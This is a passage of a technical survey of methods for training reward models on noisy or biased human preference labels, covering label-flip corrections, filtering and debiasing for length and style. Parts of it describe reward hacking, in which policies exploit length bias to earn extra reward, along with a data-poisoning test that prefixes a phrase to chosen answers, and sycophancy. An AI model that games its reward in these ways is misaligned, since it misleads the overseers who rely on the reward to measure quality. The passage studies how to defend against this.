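A reward model that filters its own training labels may discard the ones that would correct its early mistakes. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model ranks the pairs by margin and selects the top share, equal to one minus the estimated flip rate, for the other model to train on. Training also moves from pairs with large margins to pairs with small ones, so that the two models progress at a similar pace.

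The researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping some of its preference labels. They based the models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

| Labels flipped | Standard reward model | Unbiased correction (rDPO's loss) | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 65.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 64.4% | 62.8% | 74.4% |

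With 40% of the training labels flipped, CRM beat the standard model by only 1 point on HH-RLHF's own test labels. A single model that screened its own data did worse than CRM, which supports using two. But CRM works only if the two models make different mistakes. Both train on labels from the same raters, so both can learn the same length bias, and neither will then screen out the other's biased selections.

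### A separate error term for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair its own error term δ. Their method, R3M, models the probability of the reported label as σ(m + δ), where m is the margin. A large δ explains a strange label without any change to the scores. To stop the model from explaining everything this way, the loss includes a penalty of λ times the absolute value of δ, which keeps most of the terms at exactly zero. The best value for a pair has a simple formula:

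δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0}.

If a pair's margin is above log(1/λ − 1), δ is zero and the pair trains the model as usual. If the margin is below that, δ makes up the difference, and the pair's weight in training stays at λ however badly the model misranks it. With λ = 0.5, a pair at a margin of −4 has about half the weight it would have under the logistic loss. A flipped label still pushes the model in the wrong direction, but the cap on its weight limits the effect. R3M is therefore similar to the loss corrections, though it also produces a list of suspect pairs.

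Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the reward as accurately as it would from clean labels if the share of bad labels shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, though their number may increase. Raters who make mistakes at a steady rate of 10% don't meet this condition.

The method still helped in practice. With Llama 2 7B and the original labels, it raised DPO's win rate over the starting policy from 59.9 to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1% on summarization, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. In simulated robot control, the researchers also reversed the labels of the clearest pairs. With about a quarter of all labels reversed, a running robot trained with the method earned 21% of the reward it would have earned if trained on the true reward, compared with 9% under the ordinary loss, so both robots had essentially failed to learn the task.

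The share of pairs flagged depends heavily on the method and its settings (λ, in R3M's case), so it doesn't measure the flip rate. R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue pairs from HH-RLHF, while Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and preference strength was negative for 25%. R3M flagged more of the summarization pairs, 10.8%, although Wang and colleagues considered the summarization labels cleaner than those in HH-RLHF.

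### Predicting flips from features of the pair

Xu and colleagues, whose tests of uneven noise appear in the previous section, designed flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) to handle such noise. A logistic regression predicts the probability that each pair's label was flipped, using the average and difference of the two answers' lengths, probabilities, and DPO rewards. The loss follows from the same flip formula as URM, with each pair's predicted probability in place of the single flip rate. Training alternates between the regression and the policy.

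If the predicted flip probability is above one half, training reverses direction, and the policy learns to favor the answer the rater rejected.

The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs for Pythia-1B, next to the best of five other methods at each level.

| Labels reversed | HH-RLHF version: best other method | FA-DPO | UltraFeedback: best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
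| 20% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 62.0% | 98.8% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

The test that produced the striking recovery at 40% favored FA-DPO. The researchers chose which labels to reverse with a logistic model of features like those FA-DPO uses, so the errors had almost exactly the form the method assumes. The top row is better evidence of how the method handles real mistakes. The gains in accuracy there are small, and the policy's win rate was about the same as DPO's (66.9% against 67.0% on UltraFeedback, 88.7% against 87.0% on the HH-RLHF version).

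The regression is guaranteed to find the right flip probabilities if the policy already predicts true preferences correctly, but the policy needs those probabilities to learn from bad labels. In practice, an initial training phase for the regression raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99% when 20% of labels were reversed.

FA-DPO's features don't indicate which answer is longer, so the regression can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that the unreliable labels are the ones favoring the longer answer.

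### Comparing a label with those of similar answers

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, is a method for finding labels that differ from the reward model's predictions for similar answers. It works on ratings of single answers instead of pairs, and it uses optimal transport, which matches one collection of items to another so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. One collection contains the training answers with their labels, and the other contains the same answers with the reward model's predictions. The difference between two items is the distance between the answers' vector representations plus the mismatch between the label and the prediction. A label therefore has a close match if the model predicts a similar value for a similar answer.

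Ordinary optimal transport must match every item, including the wrong labels. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share and leaves the labels that match worst out of that training step. The best share to match was roughly one minus the noise rate.

The researchers measured the share of variance in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average label for every answer. On HelpSteer with simulated noise, SelectiveRM raised the share from 0.09 to 0.31. A version that had to match every label reached 0.26, so comparing similar answers brought most of the gain, and leaving labels out added the other 0.05. The effect on a trained policy was modest. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

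SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels fit their surroundings better than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when errors imitate a systematic pattern, such as a length bias. If raters usually mark padded answers as good, a careful rater's correct low mark for one of them will look out of place.

### Why noisy labels can't reveal their own flip rates

In the two-answer example with random flips, the concise answer wins 64% of the time. This fits raters who would choose it 73% of the time when judging carefully, but flip 20% of their labels. It also fits a careful choice rate of 64% with no flips, 96% with 35% of labels flipped, or 27% with 80% flipped. Collecting more labels makes the 64% estimate more precise but can't show which explanation is right.

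A developer who assumes one global flip rate can avoid this problem if some pairs are so clear that careful raters would never disagree. If the better answer wins only 80% of the time on those pairs, the flip rate must be 20% everywhere. But if each pair has its own rate, the clear pairs provide no information about the others.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, therefore add the assumption that similar inputs have similar flip rates. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), other methods limit how high the rates can be or tie them to parts of the input. A theorem in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) shows that the rates become identifiable if we can isolate the part of the input that drives the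 errors. This is hard when length drives the errors, because some answers are long for good reasons.

Another solution is to collect several labels for each input. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three are necessary and sufficient, as long as each carries some information about the truth. A group of similar answers rated good or bad has three unknowns: the share that are truly good, the rate at which raters mark good answers as bad, and the rate at which they mark bad answers as good. One label per answer supplies one frequency (how often raters say "good"), and a second and third label each add another, so three labels supply as many frequencies as there are unknowns. But the raters' errors must be independent. Three raters who all like padding will agree that a padded answer is good, and the calculation will treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

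### CleanRM: two flip rates and a small clean set

CleanRM, published in October 2026, gets the missing information from a clean set. Like SelectiveRM, it works with single answers that raters mark as good (1) or bad (0). Each input x, a prompt with one answer, has two flip rates:

- μ(x) is the probability that raters mark the answer as bad when it is good.
- ν(x) is the probability that they mark it as good when it is bad.

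Two rates can represent errors that are more common in one direction than the other. For example, raters who like padding would have a high ν on long answers and a low μ. FA-DPO can't represent this because it uses a single rate per pair.

A small network estimates both rates from the text. CleanRM then turns each noisy label r into a recovered label,

(r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3. A "good" mark becomes 1.17 and a "bad" mark becomes −0.5. These values are correct on average. A good answer is marked "good" 90% of the time and "bad" 10% of the time, so its average value is 1. A bad answer is marked "good" 30% of the time and "bad" 70% of the time, so its average value is 0.

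CleanRM estimates the rates by using optimal transport to match the recovered labels to the clean ones. The cost of a match again combines the distance between the two answers with the difference between their labels. Training adjusts the estimated rates to lower the total cost, so that recovered labels resemble the clean labels of similar answers. Comparing the labels alone would not be enough, because the overall share of good labels could be right even if the labels were assigned to the wrong answers.

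The reward model then trains on every noisy example with a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ is the loss for predicting a good label and ℓ₀ the loss for predicting a bad one, the corrected losses are

- [(1 − ν) · ℓ₁ − μ · ℓ₀]/(1 − μ − ν) for an answer that the rater marked as good
- [(1 − μ) · ℓ₀ − ν · ℓ₁]/(1 − μ − ν) for one that the rater marked as bad.

When both rates equal e, this is the unbiased correction behind rDPO. It needs correct rates that add up to less than 1.

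Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest at rates that varied with the input. The table shows the share of variance in clean test labels that each version explained.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One global rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
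| Per-input rates, different loss | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Per-input rates, unbiased loss (CleanRM) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

On HelpSteer, the uncorrected reward model did worse than a constant guess. Estimating a rate for each input improved results more than the global correction had. The "different loss" in the third row adjusts the prediction for flips, as URM does, and it did worse than the unbiased correction on all three datasets. URM had usually done better in the previous section's comparisons, so neither loss is better in every setting.

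CleanRM explained more variance than any of the twenty rival methods on each dataset. On HelpSteer, the best rival also used the clean labels and explained 29% of the variance, and SelectiveRM explained almost as much without them. So the clean set is useful, but most of the improvement over the uncorrected model is possible without one. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean labels, which would show how much the noisy 95% contributes.

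CleanRM's lead depends on the error measure. On mean absolute error, it was not the best on any dataset, and ten of the twenty competing methods beat it on HelpSteer. This may be partly because absolute error favors overconfident scores. If similar answers are good 70% of the time, predicting 1 for all of them gives a lower absolute error than predicting 0.7 (0.30 against 0.42), but a higher squared error (0.30 against 0.21).

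The researchers also trained policies against the reward models. On HarmBench, the safety score of Qwen3-8B was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with the best competing method and 0.794 with CleanRM. An AI judge gave these scores and counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 1. Training lasted only 20 updates, which the researchers chose because it didn't trigger overoptimization. The result shows that better labels can improve a policy early in training, but the experiment didn't test whether the corrected reward remains reliable under stronger optimization.

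The noise was also artificial. The flip probabilities came from a reward model trained on the original labels, so a similar model could learn their patterns. Real raters' mistakes may be harder to predict from the text.

CleanRM also leaves preference pairs to future work. It argues that products collect ratings of single answers, such as likes, more easily than comparisons. The thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update were of this kind.

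### When the clean raters share the bias

The correction is only as accurate as the labels in the clean set. Suppose that 10% of the padded answers in a group are truly good, and that ordinary raters mark 60% of them as good and never mark a good answer as bad. With correct clean labels, the estimated ν is 56% and the reward model learns the true share of 10%. If the experts who label the clean set also like padding and mark 50% of these answers as good, the estimated ν falls to 20%. The reward model then learns that half of the padded answers are good, and no one can detect the mistake from the data.

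CleanRM's experiments couldn't detect this problem, because the clean labels and the test labels came from the same source. On UltraFeedback that source was GPT-4, so the clean labels included any preference GPT-4 had for length or formatting. More careful raters may therefore not be enough. Clean labels can expose a bias only if they come from a procedure that removes its cause, such as checking facts separately or comparing answers of equal length.

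The clean set also needs to cover the kinds of answers found in the noisy data. CleanRM's proof that it finds the true rates assumes that every noisy example has clean neighbors, some good and some bad. If a rare kind of answer has none, its estimated rates are extrapolated. With 5% of the labels clean, such gaps are most likely among unusual answers, which a heavily optimized policy tends to produce.

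### Correct labels that look wrong

A label can contradict a reward model because the rater made a mistake or because the model did. Suppose 20% of labels flip at random and a reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, with errors unrelated to the flips. The model will then disagree with the label on 35% of all pairs, 15% because the label is wrong and 20% because the model is wrong. A filter that removed every disputed label would therefore discard more correct labels than incorrect ones.

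Of the remaining labels, 92% would be correct, up from 80% before filtering. But the correct ones would all belong to pairs the model already ranks correctly, so the filter would have removed everything that could teach it something new. Removing only the most confident disagreements reduces the damage, but even in the group with the lowest preference strength, GPT-4 agreed with the original rater on 16% of pairs.

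The CRM paper describes the pairs that its reward models persistently get wrong as "potentially difficult or noisy", and the loss alone can't distinguish difficult pairs from noisy ones. Bukharin and colleagues tested a simple filter by training a DPO model, removing the pairs with low margins and training again. On summarization, filtering raised the win rate from 57.7% to 62.6%, slightly better than R3M. On dialogue, it lowered the win rate from 59.9% to 55.1%, which suggests that it removed labels worth keeping.

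Pan and colleagues make the same objection to filters and use it to argue for correcting every label instead of deleting some. Correction avoids losing hard examples only if the estimated rates are right. When μ and ν sum to 0.9, the correction divides by 0.1, so a small error in either rate causes a large error in the loss.

Filtering is most harmful when the raters are biased. In the two-answer example, length-biased raters choose the padded answer 62% of the time, and a reward model trained on their labels ranks it first. A filter based on that model flags the 38% of labels that favor the concise answer. After those labels are removed, the padded answer wins every remaining comparison, and the reward model's preference for it grows without limit.

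## Third view: remove length, style and other biases from the reward

When most raters prefer a padded answer to a concise one, correcting for their random errors doesn't help, and a filter discards the few labels that favor the concise answer. A third group of researchers therefore tries to make the reward insensitive to length, formatting and other features that aren't part of an answer's quality.

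Supporters of this view argue that a policy can exploit a consistent bias on far more prompts than a random error. A random error raises the score of one answer, or of a few similar ones, so a habit that exploits it on one prompt earns nothing on most others. A length bias raises the score of long answers to almost every prompt, so a policy can earn extra reward on nearly all of them by writing more. Consistent with this, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes wordiness as the most common form of reward hacking in practice.

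To remove a bias, developers must decide how much of a feature's appeal is bias, which they can't determine from the labels alone. In the two-answer example, raters choose the padded answer 62% of the time. This would happen if raters added 1.5 points for length to an answer that is 1 point worse, but also if they were unbiased and the padded answer were 0.5 points better. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that this ambiguity is general. If every rater's bias towards a feature falls by some amount and the true reward for the feature rises by the same amount, the probability of every choice stays the same. A debiasing method therefore needs its own assumption about what makes an answer good.

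### In the data: answers to other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) assumes a causal graph in which a label has two possible causes. One is a contextual signal of quality, which depends on the prompt and both answers. The other is an artifact, or bias, which depends on the answers alone. For example, an answer's relevance depends on the question, but its length, bold text and opening phrase are the same whatever the question was.

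Ordinary preference pairs can't always separate the two, because both answers are on topic and the causes often coincide. If the longer answer were always the more helpful one, a reward model that only counted words would fit the labels perfectly. RRM, short for robust reward model, adds pairs that break this link. For each prompt, it takes the two original answers and borrows four more from two other prompts chosen at random. The new pairs get their labels from two rules:

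- an answer to this prompt beats an answer to another prompt
- two answers to other prompts tie.

Six answers form 15 pairs. Of the 14 new pairs, eight have a winner and six are ties. Suppose the chosen answer has bold text and the rejected one doesn't. In the original data, the bold answer wins its only comparison. In the enlarged data, it also beats four borrowed answers, but loses four times when it is borrowed for other prompts. Leaving out ties, its win rate falls from 100% to 56%, and the plain answer's rises from 0% to 44%. Bold text is now a weak predictor of which answer wins, and relevance is a strong one.

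The paper proves that the added pairs remove the causal link from artifact to label, but the original pairs still contain whatever bias the raters had. A flexible reward model could learn to ignore length in off-topic answers but still reward it in relevant ones. RRM therefore works only to the extent that the model generalizes from the added pairs and ignores artifacts in relevant answers too. It also isn't designed to address sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt.

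Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model from Google, on 700,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and six other sources. Their reward model reads both answers together and predicts which is better. The researchers then added more pairs. Many of these were too easy to be useful, so they kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 20 percentage points, which brought the total to 2.4 million pairs.

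Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat pairs (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers per prompt, then trained a policy on each set of pairs with DPO. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's. Using RRM raised the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the policy would win if the answers were equally long, from 33.5% to 52.5%. The raw win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, but this is a harder test for RRM because the judge favors long answers and the RRM policy's answers were 29% shorter.

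In another test, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. In best-of-8 and best-of-64 sampling, RRM then picked answers with this phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) extends this idea by using a language model to identify the attributes that make an answer good and to write the extra answers. The added pairs isolate particular attributes, which allows more precise comparisons than borrowed answers do, but the method depends on the language model identifying the right attributes.

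### In the model: a separate output for length

ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Both read the same internal representation of the answer, and their sum goes into the usual logistic loss. Training adds the term

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length),

which pushes the first correlation towards zero and the second towards one. Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles. The length output gives the model somewhere to put the raters' preference for long answers, so the quality output doesn't need to represent it. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality score alone.

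Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and trained on 22,065 pairs from the OpenAssistant dataset. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out labels fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. But on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer, accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance. One possible reason is that the correlation is measured across all the answers in a batch, which mostly come from different prompts, so it can be zero even if the model still tends to give the longer of two answers to the same prompt a higher score.

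The researchers then trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a reinforcement learning method that needs less computation. Their judge, GPT-4, favors long answers, so they compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. When answers averaged 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies beat the best policies from an ordinary reward model, even when those were trained with length penalties and limits on the reward score. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

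Liu, Xiong and colleagues later trained a Gemma policy with an ODIN reward and DPO. Its length-controlled win rate was 48.3%, compared with 33.5% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, but its raw win rate was lower, at 37.1% compared with 41.1%.

### After training: subtract what length predicts

Developers can also correct a finished reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats each score as the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. The method fits a smooth curve of score against length across many answers, then subtracts it. Locally weighted regression finds the curve's height at a given length by fitting a straight line, with more weight on answers of similar length.

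Suppose that answers of 500 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of 1,500 characters score 2.2. A 500-character answer that scores 1.3 is then 0.3 above the average for its length, and a 1,500-character answer that scores 2.0 is 0.2 below. The calibrated score therefore ranks the shorter answer first, even though the reward model gave the longer one a higher score.

This is correct if long and short answers have the same true quality on average, as Huang and colleagues explicitly assume. If longer answers are really better, the curve includes part of that quality, and subtracting the curve removes it.

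The method calibrated 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Combined with a fixed penalty per character, it raised the RewardBench accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on average. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty alone left it at 0.21, partly because reward models use different scales, so the same penalty is too small for some and too large for others. Applying the regression to the number of headers, lists and bold phrases also raised accuracy, by 1.9 points.

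They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B with DPO on pairs chosen by the calibrated scores. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by about 9.5 points for Llama (from 41.0% to 50.5% in one run) and 7 points for Gemma (from 62.8% to 69.5%).

### After training: edit the internal features

A typical reward model turns each answer into a hidden state h, a list of numbers, and computes the score as a weighted sum w · h plus a constant. Fein and colleagues look for the direction in which h changes when an answer gets longer. They average h over padded correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to a length of 1. They call this direction p a linear probe, and remove it from every hidden state:

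new h = h − (p · h) p.

Two answers whose hidden states differ only along p then get the same score. Because both sets of answers are correct, p should represent length rather than correctness.

With the length probe, the average RewardBench 2 accuracy of five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In the old DeBERTa model, which favored long answers, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a recent Skywork model that had penalized padding in maths, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. The probe can therefore correct a bias in either direction, unlike a penalty on length.

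Fein and colleagues tested the probe only for selecting responses and did not train a policy. With best-of-64 selection on maths problems, the probe raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval prompts, they needed a new probe built from similar prompts, which improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models. Best-of-64 corresponds to a KL of only about 3, so these results provide little evidence about harder optimization.

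BiasReducer, by Liu, Miao and colleagues, leaves h alone and edits the weights w. It first learns to recognize attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy in the hidden state, using controlled rewrites of answers. For each attribute, it finds the direction C in which the hidden state varies with that attribute, and changes the weights to

new w = w − λ · [(w · C)/(C · C)] · C.

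With λ = 1, the edit removes the entire component of w along C. The researchers choose λ separately for each attribute and limit how far accuracy on held-out pairs may fall. For a new dataset, BiasReducer selects the attributes that most affect the scores there, without using preference labels.

The edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena votes for the response with the less attractive style. These tests focus on misleading features, so a reward model that simply penalized style would also score well on much of them.

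The policy experiments are more convincing. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt. With the original 7-billion-parameter reward model, Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward model, the average grew to only 285 words, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the answers' quality slightly higher (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). Llama 3.2 3B's average answer grew from 301 to 318 words with the original reward model and shrank to 291 with the edited one, with almost identical quality ratings.

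*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that edits individual neurons throughout the reward model. It targets biases related to length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, CIRM finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with it. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, CIRM holds those neurons at their median values, which approximates comparing answers that are alike in these features.

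CIRM changes less than 2% of the neurons, mostly in early layers, and has little effect on accuracy. On RewardBench, a 2-billion-parameter reward model went from 89.0% to 89.1% and a 7-billion-parameter one from 86.7% to 86.8%. Even on pairs where the shorter answer is better, the larger model improved by only 0.1 points, from 77.9% to 78.0%.

Policies trained with DPO gained more. With pairs chosen by the smaller reward model, Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9% and its raw win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, while its answers stayed about the same length. With the same reward model, Gemma 2 9B's length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.4 points and its raw win rate fell by 0.6 points.

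### In the likelihood: a bias for each rater

BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, puts the bias into the formula for how raters choose. Let δ(y) be 1 if answer y has a feature that the developer has declared, such as extra length, and 0 otherwise. Rater k has a bias θₖ towards the feature and picks A over B with probability

σ( r(A) + θₖ · δ(A) − r(B) − θₖ · δ(B) ).

Ferrara and colleagues replace the reward with DPO's expression for it, as in ordinary DPO. The prompt-dependent term cancels again, which leaves

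loss = −log σ( m + θₖ · [δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)] ),

where m is DPO's usual margin. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together. Suppose m is 0 and the rater's bias is 1. If the rater chose the answer with the feature, the pair gets a weight of 0.27, because the bias already explains part of the choice. If the rater chose the answer without it, the weight is 0.73. When the two answers don't differ on the feature, the weight stays at 0.5.

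The votes determine how biased the raters are relative to one another, but not how biased they are on average. By default, training starts from the initial policy with every bias set to zero, and aims to keep the feature as common as it was in that policy. In the two-answer example, this would leave the padded share at 10%, as Shapira and colleagues' penalty would. Lowering it further would require evidence about padding from outside the votes.

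The researchers tested BA-DPO on two datasets, with policies of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the first, they added signatures to UltraFeedback answers and simulated 60 raters with known biases towards certain names. The second, MultiPref, contains judgments from 227 real raters. Its declared feature was whether an answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other.

| Measure | Policy size | Before | DPO | BA-DPO |
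|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures with a woman's name | 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Signatures with a woman's name | 8 billion | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Average length in tokens | 0.5 billion | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Average length in tokens | 8 billion | 310 | 378 | 344 |

The signature test suited the method because the simulated raters followed the method's formula exactly. With real raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the added length.

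The results in the table come from a version that estimates one bias shared by all raters. Estimating a separate bias for each rater produced almost the same policies, because a policy isn't given the rater's identity and can learn only what the raters have in common. But the individual estimates correlated with the simulated raters' true biases at 0.95 and 0.98, so developers could use them to find biased raters.

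### Objectives that name no bias

All of these methods except the two that add training pairs need a list of features to remove, and a policy may exploit a feature that nobody listed. Other researchers place general limits on what a reward model can learn, hoping that it will learn fewer accidental patterns.

*InfoRM* (2024) uses an information bottleneck. The reward model first compresses each answer into a noisy summary S and computes the score from S alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), an extended version, trains it to maximize

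log σ( g(S chosen) − g(S rejected) ) − γ · (KL for the chosen answer + KL for the rejected answer),

where g turns a summary into a score. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of an answer's summary is from a fixed distribution that is the same for all answers. A summary that carries more information about its answer costs more, so the reward model should keep only what helps predict the label. *InfoRM* also uses the summaries to detect overoptimization during policy training.

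A bottleneck should remove details that predict labels only by accident. It is less likely to remove length, which takes very little information to represent and helps predict biased labels. In the OpenAssistant test data that Chen and colleagues used, the chosen answer was longer in 66% of pairs.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from a limited number of factors:

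r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Here θ describes how strongly each factor is present in an answer, and Φ is the value of that factor across all answers. The model learns a probability distribution for each. Neither can be negative, so both have Gamma priors, a standard choice for such quantities. These priors push most values toward zero. Sparse θ values are meant to separate factors that an ordinary reward model mixes together, and sparse Φ values are meant to drop factors that don't reliably predict preferences.

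Duan and colleagues report less overoptimization and better performance on unfamiliar data than strong alternatives. But their argument for debiasing is strongest for weak or unreliable patterns. If raters consistently reward length, the model learns a factor for length as easily as one for accuracy.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, by Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), attributes overoptimization mainly to hidden states that vary too much in size. Since the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, an unusually large state can produce an extreme score. The researchers add batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which applies a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. Two answers with scores of 2 and −2 add nothing to the sum, while scores of 6 and 2 have the same margin but add 8. The penalty therefore discourages extreme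 scores without directly opposing a large margin.

Hong and colleagues report gains of more than 5% over the best existing 8-billion-parameter reward models on complex preference tasks. When they used their own 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO, answers on AlpacaEval 2 became 40% shorter and the win rate rose by 7%. The penalty does not measure length, so some of the extra length in ordinary training may come from extreme scores on unusual answers rather than directly from raters' preferences. The benefit may depend on the setting. *BaseReward* (2025), which developed a reward model for text and images, tried a similar penalty but left it out of the default training recipe.

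*reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. The training also made the models more robust to other kinds of rewriting, roughly halving the accuracy they lost on difficult chat pairs. Policies aligned with these reward models won up to 59% of comparisons against policies aligned with a standard one. Paraphrasing can reveal sensitivity to wording, but it is unlikely to reveal a bias toward flattery, because a paraphrase of a flattering answer is usually still flattering.

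### When length is part of quality

The main objection to these methods is that some answers need to be long. A proof needs all its steps, and a user who asks for a detailed plan wants more than two sentences. If the reward model can't use length or any features correlated with it, it may rank an incomplete answer above a complete one.

Shinoda and colleagues compared three corrections by applying each to the same 7-billion-parameter reward model, then training Llama 3 8B on the resulting preferences with DPO. Their results show how large this drawback can be. The first column gives accuracy on RM-Bench pairs in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and the second on pairs in which the wrong answer does.

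| Reward | Style favors right answer | Style favors wrong answer | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

Length regression gained 30 points on one kind of pair and lost 29 on the other, replacing a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. Fein and colleagues suggest that such corrections may fail to carry over because the regression removes the link between score and length across all prompts, while a reward model has to choose between answers to the same prompt. CIRM avoided this trade-off mostly because it changed very little.

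Neither win rate shows whether the shorter answers were worse. The raw rate is affected by the judge's preference for longer answers. The length-controlled rate removes the whole statistical effect of length, including any part that reflects quality, so it favors methods that also treat all of that effect as bias.

Some methods try to keep the useful part of a feature's effect on the reward. RRM's added pairs penalize only features that are attractive regardless of the prompt, so length can still count when the prompt calls for it. Huang and colleagues let developers subtract only a fraction of the fitted curve. Fein and colleagues accept some effect of length and aim only to stop it from putting a wrong answer above a correct one. BiasReducer's limit on lost accuracy serves a similar purpose, but the held-out labels used to measure accuracy may share the bias.

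Ferrara and colleagues check for overcorrection by comparing how accurately the policy's implicit reward predicts labels on pairs that differ in length and on pairs that don't. With DPO, the smaller policy was 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed, which suggests that it had learned to use length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 2 points. R-DPO, which subtracts a fixed length penalty, removed more of the added length but pushed the gap to −4 points, which suggests that the policy had begun to favor short answers. But the votes can't show whether a gap of zero is the right target, since some of the preference for longer answers might be justified.

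Other features, such as stated confidence, are even harder to separate from quality. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer high stated confidence when an answer is correct and low stated confidence when it is wrong. Removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the preference had carried real information. Removing half as much left the second model's correlation unchanged at 0.35.

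For sycophancy, they found no linear edit that reduced agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. In the BiasReducer experiments, though, the judge's sycophancy scores were lower after training with the edited reward (0.04 against 0.08 for Qwen3-4B, and 0.03 against 0.11 for Llama 3.2 3B). Those scores don't show whether the policies also agreed less often with users who were right.

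Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the raters' average bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. CleanRM gets the same kind of information from its clean set. This would let developers keep rewarding length to the extent that it makes answers better. They haven't tested the idea, and it depends on finding raters who can recognize when a longer answer is better without favoring length itself.

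## Fourth view: train several reward models and distrust their disagreements

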